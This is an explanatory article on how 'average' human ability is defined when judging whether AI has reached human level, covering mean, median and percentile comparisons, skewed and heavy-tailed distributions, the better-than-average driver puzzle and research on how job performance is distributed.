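# Mean and typical human ability: what "average" means when judging whether an AI has reached human level

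## What "average" can mean

Claims that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached "human level" usually compare the system's score with an average over some group of people. "Average" is a loose word. It covers several different numbers, and where a skill varies a great deal from person to person these numbers can lie far apart, so that a system beats one of them and falls well short of another. Take the claim "this AI writes better than the average person". It has at least four readings:

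- The AI's writing scores above the mean, which is the total of everyone's scores divided by the number of people.
- The AI writes better than the median person, the one with half the population below and half above.
- The AI writes better than the average practitioner, where only people who write regularly, or for a living, count.
- The AI's text is better than the average piece of published text, whoever wrote it.

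The average text and the average writer are easy to confuse. The median English text online is better than half the texts there, but that doesn't determine what share of people could write as well. A few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the screenwriter John August (2022), in *How ChatGPT resets the levels*, passed on a listener's argument that the program was about as good as the average writer on the Internet. To represent the average quality of English writing online, August picked a news article about holiday seafood prices and a marketing post from the fitness company Peloton. He thought that not every English speaker could write that well, and added that if the level were a median, about half the English speakers on the Internet would fall short of it. That last step doesn't follow from a median of texts. Since many people hardly write at all, as August notes, the share who fall short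 could well be larger than half.

### Mean, median and the shape of the distribution

Suppose ten people write these amounts in a month, in thousands of words: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 30 and 150.

Together they write 200 thousand words, so the mean is 20 thousand. Nobody writes close to that, and eight of the ten write less. The median is 2.5 thousand, halfway between the amounts the fifth and sixth people write. A "typical person" in this group, meaning someone at or near the median, therefore writes about an eighth of the mean. The mode is the most common value, and this group has two modes, zero and a thousand words, with two people at each.

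A score's percentile is the percentage of the population that scores below it. An AI system that wrote 5,000 words a month would exceed seven of the ten people, which puts it at the 70th percentile. It would write twice as much as the median person and a quarter as much as the mean. A journalist could truthfully report either that the system writes more than the typical person or that it writes far less than the average.

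The mean and median differ because the distribution is skewed, meaning it has a longer tail on one side. The tail usually pulls the mean towards it, while the median stays near most of the values. The distribution for the ten writers has a long right tail. The tail is also heavy, meaning that a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total. Here, one person writes 75% of the words. Without that person, the mean drops from 20 thousand to about 5.6 thousand, while the median only drops from 2.5 thousand to 2 thousand. With a tail like this, the mean of a small sample depends heavily on whether the sample includes an extreme case.

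The choice of people matters about as much as the choice of statistic. Without the two who wrote nothing, the mean rises to 25 thousand words and the median to 3.5 thousand. Among those who wrote at least 9 thousand words, a rough stand-in for practitioners, the mean is 63 thousand and the median 30 thousand. The same ten people can therefore give an "average writer" who produces anywhere from 2.5 thousand to 63 thousand words a month. An average over pages instead of people would mostly reflect one author, who wrote three quarters of the month's output.

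The mean can also be an easier bar than the median when a few very low scores pull it down, for example on an easy test. If nine people score 90 out of 100 and a tenth, who misread the instructions, scores 0, the mean is 81. A system that scores 85 is above the mean but below nine of the ten people. In a symmetric distribution, such as the bell curve, the mean and the median are equal, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

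### The four readings in published comparisons

Statistics about average ability need careful reading, as one large study shows. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, with 100,000 people on a word test. The test asks for ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning, and a program scores how far apart the words are. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a higher mean score than the human participants. The University of Toronto, one co-author's university, reported the result under the headline *AI more creative than most*, with the qualification that this did not mean all humans.

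A higher mean score does not show that an AI is more creative than most people, because "most" is a claim about percentiles. The study supports "more creative than most" on its test only for GPT-4 at the highest temperature the researchers tried (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). At that setting, GPT-4's mean score exceeded 72% of the human scores.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found that the mean score of the top half of their participants was higher than the score of every model on their list, the newest of which dated from June 2025. This is consistent with a model beating 72% of people, because the mean of the top half is much higher than the median person's score. On a bell curve, it sits at about the 79th percentile.

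The same researchers then compared the models with human-written haiku and film synopses, using a measure of how widely the meanings in a text range, and the human writing scored higher than GPT-4's. This time the human side was collections of texts rather than the 100,000 people who took the word test. The result therefore helps show how GPT-4 compares with the average text in those collections, but it is weak evidence about whether a typical person, asked for a haiku, would do better than the model.

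Whether an AI is better than practitioners can also depend on who judges it and how researchers prepared it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI passages with passages by expert writers. When the AI had only instructions and examples in its prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing preferred the human passages, by six- to eight-fold odds. The 516 college-educated general readers favoured the AI on writing quality, with odds of 1.82, and had no clear preference on style. They also barely agreed with one another on quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained readers scored 0.41. Once the AI had trained on an author's own books, even the expert readers often preferred it, according to University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*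 (2026).

PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports an informal blind vote that agrees with the general readers' verdict. The 964 fantasy readers who took part rated the AI stories higher on average than those by established fantasy authors. Such authors are presumably well above the average practitioner, so the result is stronger than the third reading requires, though it rests on only eight stories.

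Some studies compare only texts. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 people rate short stories from a set of six, and that the AI-written ones scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. These are averages over a few stories. They don't show how AI compares with the average person, because the ratings don't measure how the human writers compare with other people.

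### Ability, output and outcome

The word counts of the ten writers measure output, which is how much a person produces. Output depends on time, opportunity and luck as well as skill. Ability is how well a person can do a task under set conditions. Outcome is what becomes of the work, such as sales, citations and prizes. The claim "this AI writes better" sounds like a claim about ability, but the evidence for it may be about any of the three.

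The word counts do not measure how well each person writes. The person with 150 thousand words may spend all day on product listings, and one of the two who wrote nothing may be a fine novelist between books. Output is an even poorer guide to ability for AI systems. A program with only the median person's ability could easily produce more text than all ten people put together, because it writes quickly and can run day and night in many copies.

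A test score is not quite the same as an ability, because it also depends on which tasks are in the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives an example in which a score falls from 62% to 40% when the mix of tasks changes, although the estimated ability stays at 4.3 on the paper's difficulty scale. Anyone who compares an AI with "the average human score" should therefore check that the AI and the humans were given the same tasks.

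People can also perform far below their ability on a given occasion. In a study by Ayers and colleagues, raters compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions with answers that physicians had posted on Reddit. They judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, and 22% of the physicians'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, found that the physicians had written 52 words on average and ChatGPT 211. Some of the human answers were a single curt line. Replies to strangers on a public forum are weak evidence of what the same doctors could do in a consultation. But they are the right comparison for a patient whose realistic alternative is the forum. Collins adds that people who debate whether AI should replace a professional tend to picture an idealised one, with skills that many real professionals lack.

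Outcomes also depend on what other people choose. Suppose that the ten writers compete for a single prize. Nine of them win nothing, so the median number of prizes is 0 and the mean is 0.1, even if the ten entries were nearly equal in quality. A small difference in ability can decide who wins, so outcomes can be far more unequal than ability. Nor can sales be safely inferred from quality. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) told 654 participants either that a short story was by a human or that it was by an AI, then asked them to assess the content and to say how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. A system that does better than people on one of these measures may not do better on the other.

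### Where the "average human" serves as a threshold

The comparison matters most in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. The wording varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a definition, common in surveys of experts, under which the system must be able to do most professions at least as well as "a typical human". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as the standard. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken of "a median human that you could hire as a coworker", in an interview quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire*. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose reporting the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms, with the sample's median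 as one landmark. Their sample would consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so its median is not the median of all adults.

Test leaderboards often include a "human" score, but the people behind that score differ from test to test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the usual figure is an average of about 70% for experts in the relevant field. On the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, *H-ARC* (2024) reports an average for paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, and warns that different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample might have changed it. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to using any single human average because they say it hides how much human performance varies and which people were tested. They would rather report what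 proportion of the world's population could succeed at tasks of a given difficulty. That figure is more informative but much harder to obtain. Most of the world's population has never been tested, so the researchers have to use a language model to make estimates.

News reports usually take over whichever average the underlying study used, and often shorten it to "the average person" or "most people". To judge a claim in that form, a reader has to do roughly the following:

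1. Work out how far apart the mean and the median are for the skill in question.
2. Find out how the skill is distributed, since the size and direction of the gap depend on it.
3. Settle whether the average runs over people or over texts.
4. Decide which people the AI ought to be compared with.
5. Check how the testers measured those people, and under what conditions.
6. Where the claim covers many skills, decide how to combine them.
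7. Choose the average that fits the decision at hand.
8. Restate the claim with the skill, the population and the type of average named, and see how much of it is left.

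## How to calculate the gap between mean and median

You can calculate the mean and median directly if you have every person's result, as with the ten writers above, whose mean was eight times their median. Published studies often give only a mean, perhaps with a standard deviation (a measure of spread, equal to the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). To estimate the median from these figures, you have to assume a shape for the distribution, and the estimate depends a good deal on the shape you assume.

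One limit holds for every shape that has a standard deviation:

|mean − median| ≤ standard deviation

The gap between the mean and the median can't exceed the standard deviation, for three reasons. First, the gap is what remains of people's average distance from the median after distances above and below it partly cancel, so it can't exceed that average. Second, the median has the smallest average distance to everyone, so the average distance from the mean is at least as large. Third, the average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation, because squaring gives extra weight to large distances.

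The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so if people average 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the median lies between 60 and 80. An AI that scores 85 has beaten the median person whatever the shape of the distribution, but whether a score of 75 does so depends on the shape. The gap can be almost a full standard deviation. If 51% of people score 0 on a task and 49% score 100, the median is 0, the mean is 49 and the standard deviation is about 50. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the limit is usually too loose to help. The ten writers have a mean of 20 thousand words and a standard deviation of 44 thousand, so the limit allows any median from zero to 64 thousand.

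In a bell curve the gap is zero, and a distance from the mean in standard deviations corresponds to a percentile. A system half a standard deviation above the mean beats 69% of people.

### Lognormal distributions

Bell curves tend to arise when many small influences add up, but some kinds of output depend on influences that multiply. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, explain this with physicist William Shockley's argument about scientists' productivity. Suppose a piece of work has ten sub-tasks and a person's productivity is the product of how well they do each one. Someone 50% better than a colleague at every sub-task is then 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as productive. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Productivity is therefore roughly lognormal, meaning that its logarithm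 roughly follows a bell curve. Sornette and colleagues note that the approach to this shape can be slow.

Let μ be the mean of the logarithms and σ their standard deviation. The median is exp(μ), since taking logarithms leaves everyone in the same order. The mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing one by the other gives

mean / median = exp(σ²/2)

The same two formulas give the share of people below the mean. On the logarithmic scale, the mean lies σ²/2, or σ/2 standard deviations, above the centre of the bell curve. The share below it is therefore Φ(σ/2), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its centre.

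| σ | 90th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Share of people below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.13 | 60% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.65 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 3.08 | 77% |
| 2 | 13.0 | 7.39 | 84% |

The gap grows slowly at first as σ increases, then very fast. At σ = 0.5 it hardly matters whether a report uses the mean or the median, but at σ = 2 a system could produce seven times as much as the median person and still be below the mean.

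The second column makes σ easier to picture and offers a way to estimate it from published percentiles, using the formula σ ≈ ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.28. If the person at the 90th percentile produces ten times as much as the median person, σ is about 1.8, the mean is about five times the median, and 82% of people are below the mean. An AI system that produced three times the median would beat 73% of people but reach only 60% of the mean.

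Modest differences on each factor can add up to a large σ. Suppose there are ten independent factors, each with a σ of 0.3, so that someone at the 84th percentile on a factor is 35% better at it than the median person. The σ of their product is 0.3 × √10, about 0.95, and the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the factors aren't independent, and people who are good at one are good at all the others, σ could be as high as 3, which would make the mean 90 times the median.

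### Pareto distributions

A Pareto distribution has a still heavier tail. Everyone is above some minimum value, x_min, and the share of people above any larger value x is (x_min/x)^α. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the mean, x_min × α/(α − 1), and the median, x_min × 2^(1/α). (The exponent in that paper is α + 1 in the notation used here.) It follows that

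mean / median = α / [(α − 1) × 2^(1/α)]

share of people below the mean = 1 − [(α − 1)/α]^α

Both formulas need α to be greater than 1.

| α | Mean ÷ median | Share of people below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.19 | 70% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 81% |
| 1.16 | 3.97 | 90% |
| 1.1 | 5.86 | 93% |

The row for α = 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20 rule", under which a fifth of the people account for four fifths of the total. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the exact exponent, which is α = log₄5 in the notation used here.

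Two distributions with the same 80/20 split can have different percentages of people below the mean. A lognormal distribution with σ = 1.68 also gives the top fifth 80% of the total, and its mean is 4.1 times its median, almost the same ratio as in the Pareto case. But 80% of people are below the lognormal mean, compared with 90% below the Pareto mean. An AI that exactly matched the mean would therefore be at the 80th or 90th percentile, depending on which distribution applied, and the two would be hard to tell apart in a small dataset.

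If α is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite. Any actual group of people still has a finite mean, but it depends so much on the largest values that the mean of one sample is "not a reliable guide" to the mean of another (*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*).

According to the same paper, few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and usually only the upper tail does. The paper's exponent for books sold in the United States, for instance, describes only titles that sold at least two million copies. Putting it into the formulas above would compare mean and median sales among those best-sellers, not among all books. Similarly, if a Pareto curve fits only the most productive tenth of a population, the population's median lies outside the curve's range and has to be found some other way.

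### Tasks that most people cannot do

Neither family of curves includes scores of zero, but on many skills, such as reading Georgian or writing a working compiler, most people score zero. When more than half the population scores zero, the median is zero and the ratio of mean to median is undefined.

If people who can't do a task score zero, the population mean is the share of people who can do it multiplied by their mean score. For example, if a tenth of the population can translate a Georgian text, and their mean score is 60 out of 100, the population mean is 6. An AI system that scores 10 beats the mean, the median and at least 90% of people, but it would be useless as a translator. "Better than the average human" is a very low bar for tasks like this, whether "average" means the mean or the median, so the informative comparison is with people who can do the task.

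Sornette and colleagues expect that productivity on some technically demanding work will come to follow this pattern, with most people producing nothing and the few who master the tools producing an enormous amount. They offer no data for this forecast.

### When low scores pull the mean down

In the cases so far, the mean is at least as hard to reach as the median. With test scores, the mean is often easier to reach, as in the earlier example where one person's 0 pulled the mean below what the other nine scored.

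This pattern is common on easy tests because scores have a ceiling. Able people bunch up just below 100%, and anyone who is tired, confused or careless can fall a long way. On a hard test the floor at 0% has the opposite effect. The same people can therefore produce a gap in either direction. Suppose that people's log-odds of answering correctly (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5:

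- On a test where the median person gets 88%, the mean is about 81%. An AI that gets 84% is above the mean but beats only about 41% of people.
- On a test where the median person gets 12%, the mean is about 19%. An AI that gets 16% is below the mean but beats about 59% of people.

Nobody's ability has changed between the two tests. So on a benchmark that is easy for people, a score just above the human mean may well be below the typical person's, and on a very hard one, a score just below the mean may be better than most people's.

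### Why most drivers can be better than average

In a well-known puzzle about averages, most drivers rank themselves as safer than the median driver. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked people in Sweden and the United States to rank themselves against the other participants. Among the Americans, 88% thought they were safer than the median driver and 93% thought they were more skilled. Among the Swedes, the figures were 77% and 69%. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the exercise online with 1,203 Americans, and over 90% ranked themselves safer than the median driver in their state.

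Most people can be better than average if "average" means the mean. For example, a few drivers have many accidents and most have none, so the mean accident rate is higher than the typical driver's. Psychologists have often overlooked this when most drivers rate themselves better than average, and have treated the result as proof of overconfidence.

Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?* ("Is it possible that the majority of drivers are safer than the average driver?"), checked this against accident records. In one dataset, 26,259 of 29,531 drivers in Connecticut (89%) had no accident between 1931 and 1933. A clean record over three years is partly luck, so Elvik also looked at the following three years. In that later period, the drivers who had been accident-free averaged 0.101 accidents each, compared with 0.199 for those who had had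 one accident and 0.700 for those who had had four. The mean for all drivers was 0.114, so the 89% with clean records did better than the mean.

Across 11 datasets, Elvik estimates that roughly 60% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean. An overlapping article in English, *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* (2013), gives about 70% to 90%. The upper figures are probably too high, because Elvik's method gives every driver with the same record the same expected number of accidents, even though some accident-free drivers are dangerous and have been lucky. If underlying accident rates follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption for accident counts, about 64% of drivers in the Connecticut data are safer than the mean. Elvik estimates that in most of the datasets, the safer majority are only 10–20% safer than the mean.

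A self-driving system that matched the mean accident rate would therefore be somewhat more dangerous than the typical driver, even though a headline writer could fairly call it as safe as the average driver.

This doesn't fully prove the people in the surveys right, because Svenson asked for ranks, which show whether someone is above the median, not the mean. No more than half of any group can be above its median. But Benoît and Dubra (2007) point out in *Overconfidence?* that more than half can reasonably *believe* they are above it, as long as they are unsure how good they are.

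In their example, equal numbers of drivers have low, medium and high skill, and their chances of an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. No driver knows their own skill level at the start. After one period, 3/5 of the drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of these should assign a probability of 5/9 to being highly skilled, 1/3 to medium and 1/9 to low, so each has good reason to think they are probably in the top third. As a result, 60% of drivers rate themselves above average without making a mistake in reasoning. The other 40% should assign a probability of 2/3 to being low-skilled, and the average beliefs across all drivers match the true proportions of each skill level.

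Benoît and Dubra (2011) conclude in *Apparent Overconfidence* that better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence, though more detailed rankings sometimes can. If people report the middle of their range of beliefs about themselves, then at most 40% of a rational population can place themselves in the top fifth, and the median self-ranking can be no higher than the 75th percentile. By this standard, Benoît and Dubra find that Svenson's Swedish answers could be rational but the American ones could not, because 46% of the Americans put themselves in the top fifth for skill and their median ranking for safety was above the 80th percentile.

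Later experiments suggest that some of the overconfidence is real. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, gave people easy quizzes and let them bet on their own rank. In one choice, participants could either win $10 if their score was in the top 30%, or draw from a bag of poker chips for a 50% chance of $10. Anyone who prefers to bet on their score presumably thinks they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30%. At most 60% of a rational population can think so, because half of that 60% would fill the top 30%. In both experiments, people placed themselves too high, although not every test the researchers ran showed this.

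### Changing the scale

Words and accidents can be counted, so it is clear how to average them. Writing quality has no natural unit, so somebody has to decide how many points a brilliant essay should get, and the mean depends on that decision.

Suppose five people's essays get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 points, and an AI's essay gets 3.5. The human mean is 4, so the AI is below average. If the examiners had used a five-point scale, giving the best essay 5 points and leaving the other marks alone, the mean would be 3 and the AI would be above average, even though the essays and their order are the same. The median is 3 on both scales, and the AI beats three of the five people on both.

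In general, a change of scale that keeps people in the same order leaves the same person in the middle and doesn't change anyone's percentile. (With an even number of people, the median is by convention halfway between the middle two, and halfway on one scale may not be halfway on another.) Comparisons with the mean are sure to stay the same only if the change multiplies every score by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. For a skill without a natural unit, whether an AI is "above the mean" therefore depends partly on the marking scheme. That seems a strong reason to prefer percentiles for such skills, unless someone can defend the spacing of the marks.

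People sometimes use the geometric mean as a compromise for skewed data, such as the times people take to complete tasks. It is the nth root of the product of the n values, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. For the essay marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 it is 2.99, very close to the median of 3. In a lognormal distribution it equals the median, so there it estimates the typical person's result. In the 80/20 Pareto distribution it is about 30% above the median, while the ordinary mean is about four times the median.

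A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, as would happen with the ten writers. The geometric mean also doesn't help when low scores have pulled the ordinary mean below the median, because it is never higher than the ordinary mean and so ends up even further from the median. If eight people score 90 and two score 30, the median is 90, the mean is 78 and the geometric mean is 72.

### Small samples

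This calculation assumes that the population mean and median are known. In practice, researchers estimate them from a sample, and if the distribution has a heavy right tail, the sample mean is usually lower than the population mean.

Suppose that 99% of people produce 1 unit of something and 1% produce 901, so that the true mean is 10. A researcher who picks 20 people at random has an 82% chance of missing the top producers, which would give a sample mean of 1. If the sample includes one of them, the mean is 46. The estimate is unbiased, since it averages 10 over many samples. But any one researcher will probably get a figure that is much too low, and an AI that produces 2 units will then appear to have beaten the average human. If the rare scores are very low instead, a small sample will usually miss them and its mean will be too high.

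Gómez-Liévano, Vysotsky and Lobo (2018), in *The Urban Wage Premium*, simulated 900 cities of different sizes and drew every inhabitant's productivity from the same lognormal distribution. Once σ was above about 3, people in larger cities appeared to be more productive on average, because a larger city was more likely to contain someone extraordinarily productive. They then sampled wage records from more than six million Colombian workers. In samples of 1% or less, chance alone produced a wage advantage of about 7% for large cities, as big as the one they estimated from the real data.

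Gómez-Liévano and colleagues give a rough rule that one person can dominate the total when the sample is smaller than exp(σ²/2), which is also the mean divided by the median. When σ = 4, this threshold is about 3,000 people, and the top person in a group of 1,000 can account for half the total.

At the values of σ in the table above, one person is less likely to dominate, but the sample mean can still be far from the true mean. Its standard error, as a fraction of the true mean, is √[(exp(σ²) − 1)/n] for a sample of n people. Reducing this to 10% takes about 170 people at σ = 1, about 850 at σ = 1.5 and about 5,400 at σ = 2. When the tail is heavy, the median is much easier to estimate than the mean. At σ = 2, about 630 people give the same relative precision.

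For a Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less, the theoretical standard deviation is infinite, so no such formula applies. The largest value in a sample typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so in the 80/20 case a sample ten times as large tends to have a maximum about seven times as large. Adding people to a study therefore keeps producing new extremes that shift the mean.

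## How to find out how a skill is distributed

The formulas in the previous section turn a measure of spread into a gap between mean and median, but the spread has to come from data. Although there is plenty of data on human performance, researchers still disagree about how performance is distributed, largely because they don't agree on what to measure.

### Bell curve or power law

For most of the twentieth century, work psychologists assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested this on 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, they counted articles in the top five journals of each of 54 fields over nine and a half years. For entertainers they mostly counted award nominations, for politicians election wins or years in office, and for athletes achievements like goals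 and home runs, as well as errors and yellow cards.

They fitted a bell curve and a Pareto curve (a power law) to each sample. They compared the fits using the chi-square statistic, which grows as the number of people at each level departs from the number the curve predicts. The Pareto curve fitted better in 186 of the 198 samples, and 11 of the 12 exceptions were groups of politicians.

The bell curve fits poorly because it predicts too few extreme cases. Among 25,006 authors in agriculture, it predicts that about 35 would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Among 3,313 Grammy nominees, it predicts that five would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

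The gap between mean and median is smaller than the term "power law" might suggest. The researchers averaged 1.9 articles, and 65.8% of them were below that mean, so they had published exactly one. The median was therefore one article, and the mean was nearly twice that. The share below the mean was 66% for errors by baseball players, 68% for terms served by US representatives, 71% for points scored by players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 83% for Emmy nominations. Under the 80/20 Pareto curve, it would be 90%. The top 1% of researchers wrote 10% of the articles, whereas under that curve the top 1% would account for about 53% of the total.

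The comparison also favored the Pareto curve from the start, because a bell curve was never a plausible description of counts that start at one and are mostly one. For researchers, the average chi-square was 44 trillion for the bell curve and about 24,000 for the Pareto curve. A curve that really described the data would have a chi-square of roughly the number of categories the data are sorted into, so the Pareto curve fitted badly too, as almost any simple curve would with samples this large. O'Boyle and Aguinis did not try a lognormal curve, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015), a critical post on mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's blog.

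### Who and what the counts leave out

A researcher needed at least one article in the chosen journals to enter the sample, and an entertainer needed at least one nomination, so people who tried and failed are missing. Suppose that for every researcher in the sample, two others had tried to get into those journals and failed. With them included, the mean would be 0.64 articles and the median zero. An AI system that produced one such article would beat the mean and two thirds of the people. Among the published researchers alone, it would match the median and fall well short of the mean.

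The samples also leave out most kinds of work. They include no secretaries, cashiers or computer programmers, as the post on mathbabe points out. Professional athletes and published scientists have already come through years of selection, and selection alone can produce skew. Marritt's blog post *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* says this point about selection was a key part of the best-known reply to O'Boyle and Aguinis. For example, if ability follows a bell curve and we keep only the people more than two standard deviations above the mean, about the top 2.3%, most of them are just over the line and a few are far beyond it. As a result, 61% are below the mean of their own group, which is not far from the 66% for researchers.

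Selection can't explain everything, though. The far tail of a bell curve thins out very fast, but the researcher at the 99.86th percentile had 26 articles, while the median researcher had one.

The reply itself came from Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*. They argued that much of the extreme skew came from the choice of measures, and set seven conditions for drawing conclusions about how performance is distributed. A measure should:

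- reflect behaviour
- combine several behaviours
- cover the full range of performers
- cover the full range of performance
- refer to a fixed period
- compare people in comparable jobs
- be free of distortion by people's motivation

Beck and colleagues used data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations. They gave examples in which a measure that failed one or more of the conditions was highly skewed, while measures that came closer to meeting them fitted a bell curve better.

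Adam Beatty, one of the three, gives examples in an article for the research organisation HumRRO. How much a salesperson sells depends partly on their territory. If a company counts the team projects each employee has led, but gives only a few employees the chance to lead one, the count will be skewed even if the employees are very similar.

How a skill appears to be distributed can depend on the measure, as basketball shows. Across 3,932 NBA players, career points had a mean of 2,671 and a standard deviation of 4,308. Beck and colleagues examined points per minute on court, which have a light tail according to *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of the evidence by Daniel and Todd (2021). A career total also depends on how many minutes the coach gives a player and how many seasons the player lasts. Slightly better scorers probably get more minutes and last more seasons.

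O'Boyle and Aguinis anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on single teams in single seasons, and the Pareto curve still fitted better in 84 of 94 cases. But these groups had only 9 to 30 players each, which is too few to learn much about a tail.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. As *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) points out, Beck and colleagues accepted that the counts in the original study were very far from a bell curve. But Beck and colleagues denied that such counts measure job performance, which they define as what people do, not the outcome. The skewed counts are therefore relevant when comparing an AI's output with people's, but they don't show that ability is equally skewed. Evidence from rates such as points per minute suggests that it often isn't.

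### More than two shapes

Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, went back to the question with seven candidate curves instead of two. They sorted the curves into four categories and linked each to a process that could produce it:

- A pure power law arises when a few people have sudden, very large and unpredictable jumps in output.
- A lognormal distribution arises when past output feeds future output, so that people who are ahead pull further ahead.
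- An exponential tail arises when people add to their output at steady but different rates. This category includes power laws that give way to a faster, exponential decline at high values.
- A symmetric or nearly symmetric distribution arises when something evens out the differences between people.

Joo and colleagues compared the curves on 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. The samples now included some ordinary jobs, such as bank tellers, grocery checkers and people who assemble electrical fixtures. An exponential tail was probably the dominant shape in 75% of the samples, which counts against the earlier conclusion that performance usually follows a pure power law.

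The change of shape affects how far the mean is above the median. In a plain exponential distribution that starts at zero, the mean is 1.44 times the median and 63% of people are below the mean. O'Boyle and Aguinis mostly reported shares below the mean of 66% to 71%, which are closer to that 63% than to the 90% for the 80/20 curve. A power law with an exponential cutoff can have a larger gap between mean and median than the plain exponential, depending on where the cutoff comes.

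Inferring the cause of a distribution from its shape is harder to justify. Joo and colleagues acknowledge that several processes may operate at once, and other processes can produce the same curve. For instance, the top 2.3% of a bell curve looks much like an exponential distribution, so a sample of elite performers could have an exponential tail just because of how they were selected. Daniel and Todd give little weight to this line of research because they doubt its statistical methods. They add that people can usually tell a heavy tail from a light one by eye, but that it is hard to tell one kind of heavy tail from another. The share of the total that the top 1% produce is safer to report than the name of a curve.

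### Ordinary jobs and exceptional ones

The main evidence on ordinary jobs is a meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), which Daniel and Todd summarise. It found that the standard deviation of job applicants' output, divided by the mean, was 0.19 in low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier, 0.32 in medium-complexity jobs such as cook, and 0.48 in high-complexity jobs such as physician.

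Output in the low- and medium-complexity jobs appears to follow a bell curve, so the mean and the median are about equal. Output in the high-complexity jobs does not, and Hunter and colleagues don't say what distribution it follows. If it is lognormal, σ is about 0.45, the mean is 11% above the median, and 59% of people are below the mean. So for most paid work, it may hardly matter whether a report uses the mean or the median, provided the AI is compared with people who apply for that kind of job.

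Daniel and Todd calculate that the top 1% of workers produce 3.0% of the total in the low-complexity jobs and 3.7% in the medium-complexity ones. These figures look about twice as large as they should be. A bell curve with the spreads that Hunter and colleagues report gives 1.5% and 1.8%. To produce 3.7% of the total, the top 1% would have to average 3.7 times the mean, yet in the same review a worker better than 9,999 in 10,000 produces only 2.2 times the median. Daniel and Todd warn that they did not check every number thoroughly.

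The correction affects one of their conclusions. They compare the 3.7% with the 4.0% of papers written by the most prolific 1% of career scientists, and infer that a light-tailed and a heavy-tailed distribution can be almost alike in practice. With the corrected figure, scientists' papers are about twice as concentrated as cooks' output.

The table below uses the corrected shares for the two kinds of ordinary job and Daniel and Todd's figures for the rest. The last column comes from the formulas in the previous section.

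| What is counted, and among whom | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of applicants for low-complexity jobs | 1.5% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Output of applicants for medium-complexity jobs | 1.8% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Exponential curve, for comparison | 5.6% | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Citations to scientists with long careers | 7.2% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
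| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% | 26 | 3.3 |
| Value of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator | over 80% | – | – |

Skewed distributions differ from one another far more than the mildest of them differs from a bell curve. Daniel and Todd therefore suggest asking how heavy a distribution's tail is over the range that matters, rather than whether the distribution is heavy-tailed.

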